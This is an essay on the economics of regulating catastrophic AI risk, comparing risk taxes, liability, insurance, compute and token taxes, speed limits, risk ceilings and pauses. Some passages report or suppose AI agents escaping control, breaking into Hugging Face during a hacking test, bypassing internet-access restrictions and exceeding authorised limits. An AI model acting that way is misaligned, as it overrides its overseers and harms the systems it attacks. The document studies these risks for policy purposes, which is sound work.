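If a run adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans, it causes 34,000 deaths on average. At $10 million per death, the developer would owe $340 billion, or $1,000 per American. That is roughly the extra pay workers ask for to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Studies of wages measure risks of about this size, so this figure has better evidence behind it than the planner's thresholds of several percent.

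The developer would pay before the run, whether or not anything later went wrong. It would go ahead only if it expected to earn more than $340 billion. It would also have a reason to be careful, because halving the added risk would save it $170 billion.

The tax alone would stop some runs that are worth the risk to society, because developers keep only part of the gain. The government would have to add a subsidy for the benefits that go to other people.

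The $340 billion also leaves out the 7.9 billion people abroad. Valuing their lives at $1 million each, an illustrative figure, would add $790 billion. A national government has little reason to charge for the risk to them.

### Who could measure the 0.01 percent?

Regulators have no test that measures the probability that a training run will lead to extinction. If their estimate were ten times too low or too high, the tax would be $34 billion or $3.4 trillion, and the higher figure is about three times Anthropic's value at its share sale. Experts disagree by far more than tenfold, and LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

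A developer could also argue that its run adds no risk because a rival would soon do the same run. If the regulator accepted this argument from every developer, none would pay and the risk would remain.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that estimating such risks is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but argues that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate, at least implicitly. This is true of bans and approvals, because a regulator must weigh the same unknown risk against the benefits. With a tax, the regulator does not have to estimate the developer's profits. But setting the tax requires an exact figure for the risk, which developers will contest in court, while a regulator can require sensible precautions without one.

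### Charging for harm or testing first

Courts could avoid forecasting harm by waiting until it occurs, but limited liability would weaken the deterrent, and after human extinction nobody could pay or collect damages. Noema points out that once a disaster is sure to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles compare such charges with direct regulation. In their 2026 model, a developer can sell an algorithm in two periods. In the first, it can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited group, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it sells to everyone or withdraws the algorithm. Each additional user does some harm to everybody else, for example by making fraud more common, and the developer bears at most one person's share of that harm.

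For example, an algorithm might be worth $50 to each user in a society of 1,000 people. Each user does an average of 10 cents of harm to every person and to the developer, or $100.10 in total. Society would be better off without the algorithm, but a developer that charges $50 and bears 10 cents of harm per user will release it.

There is a 10 percent chance that each user does $1 of harm to everybody, and otherwise there is no harm. The table shows how much the developer expects to keep per user under different taxes if it releases the algorithm.

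| Tax | Expected to keep | Releases? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49.90 | Yes |
| On realised harm, developer agrees about the risk | −$50.10 | No |
| On realised harm, developer expects 4 cents of harm instead of 10 | $9.96 | Yes |
| On realised harm, tax can't exceed revenue | $44.90 | Yes |
| On expected harm, tax can't exceed revenue | −$0.10 | No |

A tax on realised harm fails if the developer is too optimistic or has limited liability. A tax on expected harm, which the regulator sets in advance from its own estimate, leads to the right release decision. It takes all the revenue only when society would be better off without the algorithm.

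The tax is less effective at getting the developer to test on the right number of people. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects better results, so it values the test more. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that values the results 50 percent more than the regulator will test on 2.25 times as many people as the regulator would choose. Limited liability makes this worse, because in the example each tester costs society $50.10 but costs the developer only 10 cents once the tax has taken all the revenue.

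The regulator could charge optimists more, but it can't observe what developers believe, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. They propose that the regulator cap the number of people a developer can test an algorithm on, then use the results to decide whether to approve it. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each will test on as many people as the cap allows. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the risk, but not the developer's.

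This conclusion is stronger than in the 2024 version, where developers also chose how novel to make the algorithm. There, Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing and approval were only second best, because a developer could still build something too risky. A threat to reject everything except the ideal algorithm would not be credible, because once a developer had built a different one that was still useful, the regulator would do better to approve it.

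In the 2026 version, which takes the algorithm as given, testing with approval achieves the social optimum. The 2024 version's weaker conclusion about testing is probably the better guide for frontier AI, because deciding what to build is a large part of the danger. In the 2024 version, a tax on expected harm also achieved the optimum, even under limited liability, if everyone agreed about the risk, but in the 2026 version it leads to tests that are too large.

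The advantage of approval over a tax on expected harm applies only to the test, so it is narrower than the 2026 abstract suggests. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the ideal numbers works just as well, though such a tax is effectively regulation.

They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks. If a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the economic model is either to allow it or to forbid it, which brings back the problem of measuring the risk.

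### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $100 million of damage before engineers shut it down. The developer would pay the $100 million in compensation, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same kind of failure could have caused.

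For the developer to expect to pay $340 billion, the court would have to set damages at $340 billion divided by the probability of a near miss. The illustrative figures below are for a firm worth $1 trillion.

| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed | Share of the ideal tax the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $680 billion | 100% |
| 34% | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 10% | $3.4 trillion | 29% |
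| 1% | $34 trillion | 3% |

The scheme therefore works fully only when near misses are common. In the discussion under his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that it would work poorly if developers expected few of them. He also warns that companies might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk.

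*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim of punitive damages as making developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. An optimistic developer expects to cause little harm, and so to pay little, which means Guerreiro and colleagues' objection to taxes on realised harm applies here too.

Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. At present they would have to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and American courts don't count holding back the system as one. Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, an existing legal category.

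Punitive damages face higher legal barriers. They currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would also let companies know the rule in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also says that accidents linked to the larger danger may be hard to identify, and that the signal to developers would be too indirect and noisy to make them much more careful.

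### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. Weil would require companies to hold liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced AI, and to hold more of it for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Suppose the law requires $100 billion of coverage. If the developer puts the chance of such a loss at 0.1 percent and the insurer puts it at 1 percent, the insurer will charge at least $1 billion for coverage that the developer considers worth $100 million. To go ahead, the developer must either pay that price or convince the insurer that the system is safer.

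Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a precedent for making AI developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would have to insure against this liability, and Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter rules. He would also cap the liability, which should make the risk easier to insure but gives developers no reason to prevent harm beyond the cap. Trout says the scheme is not a substitute for regulation.

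An insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, and it would pay none after an extinction, so its break-even price for that risk is zero. Compulsory insurance can still reduce the risk of extinction if the same failures also cause survivable accidents.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests having the government act as insurer of last resort, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and charge developers according to their risk. The paper argues that accurate fees would lead to fewer lawsuits than punitive damages and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce. Such a fee is close to the ideal tax, so someone would again have to estimate the 0.01 percent.

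Developers could also insure one another. Under a plan described on Oxford Law Blogs, the leading firms would together cover damages that one of them can't pay. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could approximate from its computing power and AI revenue. If a firm worth $1 trillion caused $3 trillion of damage, its rivals would owe the other $2 trillion. This would give the firms a reason to watch each other, but the one that caused the damage would still lose only $1 trillion. A formula based on size would also charge a careful firm as much as a careless one of the same size.

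The insurance market may not be ready for these measures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but Guerreiro and colleagues point to major insurers trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. If no insurer would sell the required cover, compulsory insurance would in effect ban the AI activities it applied to.

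### Taxing computing power

Computing power is much easier to measure than the risk of extinction. Jones ends his July 2025 slides by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

A uniform tax on chips or computing power falls equally on dangerous and safe runs that use the same amount of computing power. Suppose two runs each use $10 billion of computing power and are each worth $100 billion to their developers. One adds 0.01 percent to the extinction risk and the other adds 0.001 percent. The ideal taxes, $340 billion and $34 billion, would stop the first and allow the second. A uniform tax on computing power would stop both or allow both, and a developer could not lower its tax by making its run safer.

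It can even raise the risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The paper's subtitle refers to a "safety tax", which is not a government tax but the extra cost of making a system safe. In the model, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

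s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), with performance p = B · X_p^β

X_s and X_p are the computing power used for safety and for performance. The exponents α and β measure how much extra computing power improves safety and performance, respectively. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems get stronger, and A and B are constants.

Suppose a tax leads the developer to halve both uses. Less safety work multiplies the odds by 2^(−α), and weaker performance multiplies them by 2^(θβ). The odds improve only if θβ is greater than α, or

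θ > α/β

Jensen and colleagues find that this condition also holds when identical developers respond to a higher price and to each other. They checked this by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove it. The illustration below starts from a 10 percent risk of disaster and sets α and β to 0.5.

| θ | Risk if both uses halve | Risk if only performance halves |
|---|---|---|
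| 0.5 | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 5.3% |

When θ is 1, the tax slows progress and leaves the risk unchanged. People should therefore favour a tax on computing power if they believe that stronger systems will be much harder to control, and oppose it, even on safety grounds, if they believe that safety research will easily keep up. There is little evidence about which belief is right. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but a chatbot's polite answers are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

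If the government exempted computing power used for safety, the tax would lower the risk at every value of θ in the table, as the last column shows. But developers would gain by relabelling other research as safety work, as they would under a spending mandate.

The model also has few developers, and none can enter or leave the race. Another reason for caution is that scarcer resources can make a few firms more reckless in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race. Pinter, however, found that a small charge on AI capacity usually helps a little.

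Jensen and colleagues find that subsidies can also increase the danger. A moderate subsidy can do so even when it goes to the developer that fears a disaster more, because its rival then cuts corners to keep up. In many cases it is safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, because this relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to cut corners. If the size of the prize doesn't depend on performance, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can't compete and it can concentrate on safety.

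### Taxing tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage tax on the tokens that final customers buy. They want the tax to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI took over people's work, and to let countries without their own AI companies share in the gains.

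They prefer this to a tax on the number of calculations (a FLOP tax), because a developer that halved the calculations behind each answer would halve its FLOP tax while replacing just as much human work. The same objection applies to catastrophic risk, since a more efficient algorithm doesn't make a dangerous system safer. But a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, and it can apply to training.

A token tax is a poor way to reduce extinction risk because it doesn't cover the most dangerous activities. Developers would owe nothing for training a model or for using their own models to build stronger ones, since neither involves a sale to a final customer. The tax would reduce the risk only indirectly, by making AI less profitable.

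A token tax would also be hard to enforce, because companies could under-report tokens or run open models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues propose having cloud providers check the companies' figures, charging a standard rate when the checks fail, and opening the models to auditors as a last resort. They acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved technical problems.

### What governments have adopted

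The European Union has come closest to a policy of testing with approval. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was the first financial regulator to try sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 others have since followed. The AI Act also treats the computing power used to train a model as a sign of risk, but it uses this to decide which models face stricter rules, not to tax them.

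The United States relies mainly on ordinary liability law, consumer protection and industry-specific rules, applied after harm has occurred. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this approach reasonable if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, but it leaves the largest disasters uncovered.

In 2026, advocates of the other measures were still presenting them as proposals. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil would set out his plan for strict liability, insurance and punitive damages. Irwin and colleagues ask researchers to study token taxes before governments introduce them. They also warn that the United States could block such taxes abroad, as it tried to block Europe's digital services taxes by threatening retaliatory tariffs.

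## Pauses, speed limits and risk ceilings

Instead of taxing AI development, a government can limit it directly by capping how much computing power developers use, how fast they advance or how much risk they create. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a regulator does better to set a price and let firms respond, and when it does better to set the quantity itself.

### When a limit beats a tax

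Weitzman points out that a regulator who knew everything could get the same result with a tax or a limit, and would need the same information to set either one correctly. The choice between them matters only when the regulator has to guess and can't quickly correct the guess.

Suppose a regulator wants the industry to use 50 units of computing power for training, because it expects the 50th unit to be worth $50 million to the firms and to do $50 million of harm. Each further unit is worth $1 million less to the firms, and the regulator's estimates of these values may all be $10 million too high or too low. Under a tax of $50 million a unit, the firms would use 60 units if the estimates were too low and 40 if they were too high. Under a limit, they would use 50 in both cases. The illustrative table shows the average loss compared with the best choice.

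| Harm rises with each further unit by | Loss with the tax | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| $1 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $4 million | $160 million | $10 million |

The limit is better when harm rises more steeply than the firms' value falls, so that a small excess does great damage. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Paying a set price per flight would get them at the lowest cost, but too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so ordering the right number is safer.

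A limit on AI computing power is better than a tax only if the risk added by each unit rises steeply. A huge possible loss is not enough, because if every unit added the same small risk of extinction, the harm per unit would be enormous but constant, and a tax would do better. Regulators are much less sure about the harm than about firms' profits, but this favours neither policy. If the 50th unit did twice the expected harm, firms would use too much computing power under both.

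Countries may disagree about whether to use a tax or a limit. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each country should apply the rule to its own costs and benefits, even when pollution crosses borders. In the table's last row, the harm to a country that bore only a tenth of the total would rise by $0.4 million per unit, so the country would choose a tax where the world needed a limit.

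Limits also have a legal advantage over fines. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (*Regulation and responsible innovation*, 2026) point out that regulators generally need proof of harm to impose a fine, but can sometimes ban a product as a precaution.

### A speed limit for a firm that knows more

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that scales up a technology and can't scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and people learn which by using it and by waiting. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or how much of the harm the firm takes into account. It assumes only that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is.

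They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows or wants within those assumptions. At each date, the regulator uses its own evidence to work out how far it would take the technology itself, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm can go slower, and the limit changes as the regulator gets new evidence.

In a one-step example, the technology brings society a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 3 if it is bad, so society should use it only if the chance that it is bad is below 25 percent. The firm counts only half of the harm, so it would go ahead at anything up to 40 percent. A regulator who puts the chance at 30 percent forbids the technology, but allows it if later evidence lowers the estimate to 20 percent. If the firm then learns privately that the chance is 45 percent, it stops by itself. Society would always agree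 with the firm's decision to stop, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. But if the firm's private estimate is between 25 and 40 percent, the firm goes ahead, and the limit doesn't prevent this because the regulator doesn't know the firm's estimate.

When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to change halfway. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their results still hold if safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time.

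Their model has only one firm, so it leaves out races between firms. It also leaves out firms that are too cautious, which a speed limit can't speed up, and it can't be used to work out how fast AI development should go. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

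### Promising both safety and speed

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers how a regulator should pace AI development when it doesn't know how much danger a month of safety research removes. The regulator makes two promises, which Gan bases on proposals by the AI Futures Project. It will cap the danger in any month, and it will delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

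A lab divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, capability research and safety research. The danger in each month is

danger = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from having a model of the current strength, and k × pace is the danger from advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger.

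Gan reuses the scenario from his race model, in which development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, and such a steep rise favours a limit over a tax. He assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. He fits this figure to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent.

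Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab must halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab spends all its computing power on safety, so the work takes 17.2 months in total. The lab has at most 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and the 12 more that the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

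He then describes a policy that can, in which the lab stops developing stronger models for 12 months and puts everything into safety research. After that it follows its original development path, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (Gan's assumption = 1) | Can it promise both? | Services lost over five years |
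|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety work first | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety work first | 4.1% |

In both cases where the answer is yes, the risk of catastrophe could still be as high as 8 percent. The 13 percent is an average over five years, and customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The policy relies on early safety research still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models got stronger, the policy would fail even at the productivity Gan assumes.

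Evidence about the productivity of safety research is very valuable to a regulator, who without it must accept uncertainty about either the danger or the dates. A risk ceiling fixes the danger but delays the dates, by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes the share of computing power for each use keeps the dates the same but lets the danger vary.

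A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If the companies stayed exactly at it for 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Total risk under his policy is much lower only because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on total risk would solve this problem, but it would have to meet the same deadline.

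### What a pause gains and loses

In Gan's model, a month's pause is worth

m × A − w

where A is the danger still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the present model running for that month. Early on, A is large and w is tiny. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9, when little danger is left to prevent and the existing model is already dangerous.

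A 12-month pause at the start, with the capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, would cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom's suggestion of hurrying to AGI and then pausing does noticeably better than pausing at the start only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If productivity tripled and half of the early knowledge were lost, the best pause would start in month 9.2 and leave a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

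If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. Holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power instead of 50 percent would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab would return with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels faster. The result for the pause assumes that advancing twice as fast is twice as dangerous per month. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than that, the pause could add risk.

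Gan doesn't count the people who would die while waiting for better medicine, about 0.8 percent of humanity each year. If a successful AI could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost during the delay. Bostrom's model implies that the risk would have to fall by about 2.5 points, because it spreads deaths evenly over 40 years. This overstates deaths in the near term, since many people alive today are young.

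Gan's pause easily meets both thresholds in his own scenario, but under less favourable assumptions the result depends on the threshold. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and safety research were a tenth as productive as he assumes, his formula implies that the same pause would lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points.

A pause also delays economic growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI could soon drive most other innovation. Houlden weighs this delay against the reduction in risk in his extension of Jones's model, this time assuming that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. He reports that a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent is worthwhile only if γ is close to 1, and then only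 with the larger reduction or a low discount rate.

Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. If each year of waiting removes about 10 percent of the remaining risk, his table shows pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases and no pause in most others. In August 2025 he added a correction, because his program had found the best pause among similar lengths instead of the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is optimal in more cases.

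An illustrative calculation with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent agrees with the correction. The best pause is about 14 years, after which the planner runs the AI for six years at a total risk of 1.5 percent. Without a pause, the planner would run it for about two and a half years at a total risk of 2.4 percent. The planner loses little by waiting because ordinary growth continues. In the same calculation, a six-month pause brings a gain of less than a tenth of a percent, whereas Houlden reports a loss, so the model is a poor guide to short pauses. It also leaves out gains in life expectancy, which would shorten the best pause.

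A country that pauses may be overtaken by rivals that don't. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Suppose a pause would cut the leader's own risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, but a rival that overtook it would run a risk of 90 percent. The pause would still lower the overall risk if the chance of being overtaken were below 80 percent. If the rival's risk were also 75 percent, the pause would lower the overall risk unless the rival was certain to overtake. This calculation covers only the risk of catastrophe, and a government may also care a great deal about who wins.

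### The pauses of 2026

The pauses companies have actually made are much shorter. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused all work in which its most capable models use tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

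In Gan's scenario, two weeks of safety work at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to about 72 percent. A short pause can also be worth its cost to a firm that counts only its own losses. The firm in the earlier illustrations expects to gain $5 trillion and has $6 trillion at stake. If delay costs it 10 percent a year, a two-week pause costs about $19 billion, so the firm should pause if doing so lowers its own chance of failure by about 0.3 percentage points.

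Hacking incidents give such a firm several reasons to stop, since they worry customers and attract regulators. They may also have raised the companies' estimates of the danger without changing how much of the loss the companies take into account. The US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the labs before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

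Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further, calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Gan summarises its case as the hope that slower progress could give safety research an extra year or two. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

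This is weak evidence that the companies take other people's losses into account. In Gan's race model, even labs that care only about themselves gain by slowing down together. Leading companies might also welcome rules that hold back competitors.

A pause would be better evidence if it followed a warning known only inside the company. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But customers wouldn't want such a model either, and OpenAI was already under investigation.

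A company that counted everyone's losses would be more willing to stay paused while rivals advanced, whereas Anthropic's present policy makes a pause depend on its lead. Such a company would also ask for a slower common pace than the one that is best for the labs, and would let outside evaluators stop a training run. If companies pause because of pressure from regulators and customers, their pauses should follow public incidents and end when attention fades. To check this, researchers would need the dates of both internal warnings and pauses. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could record them.
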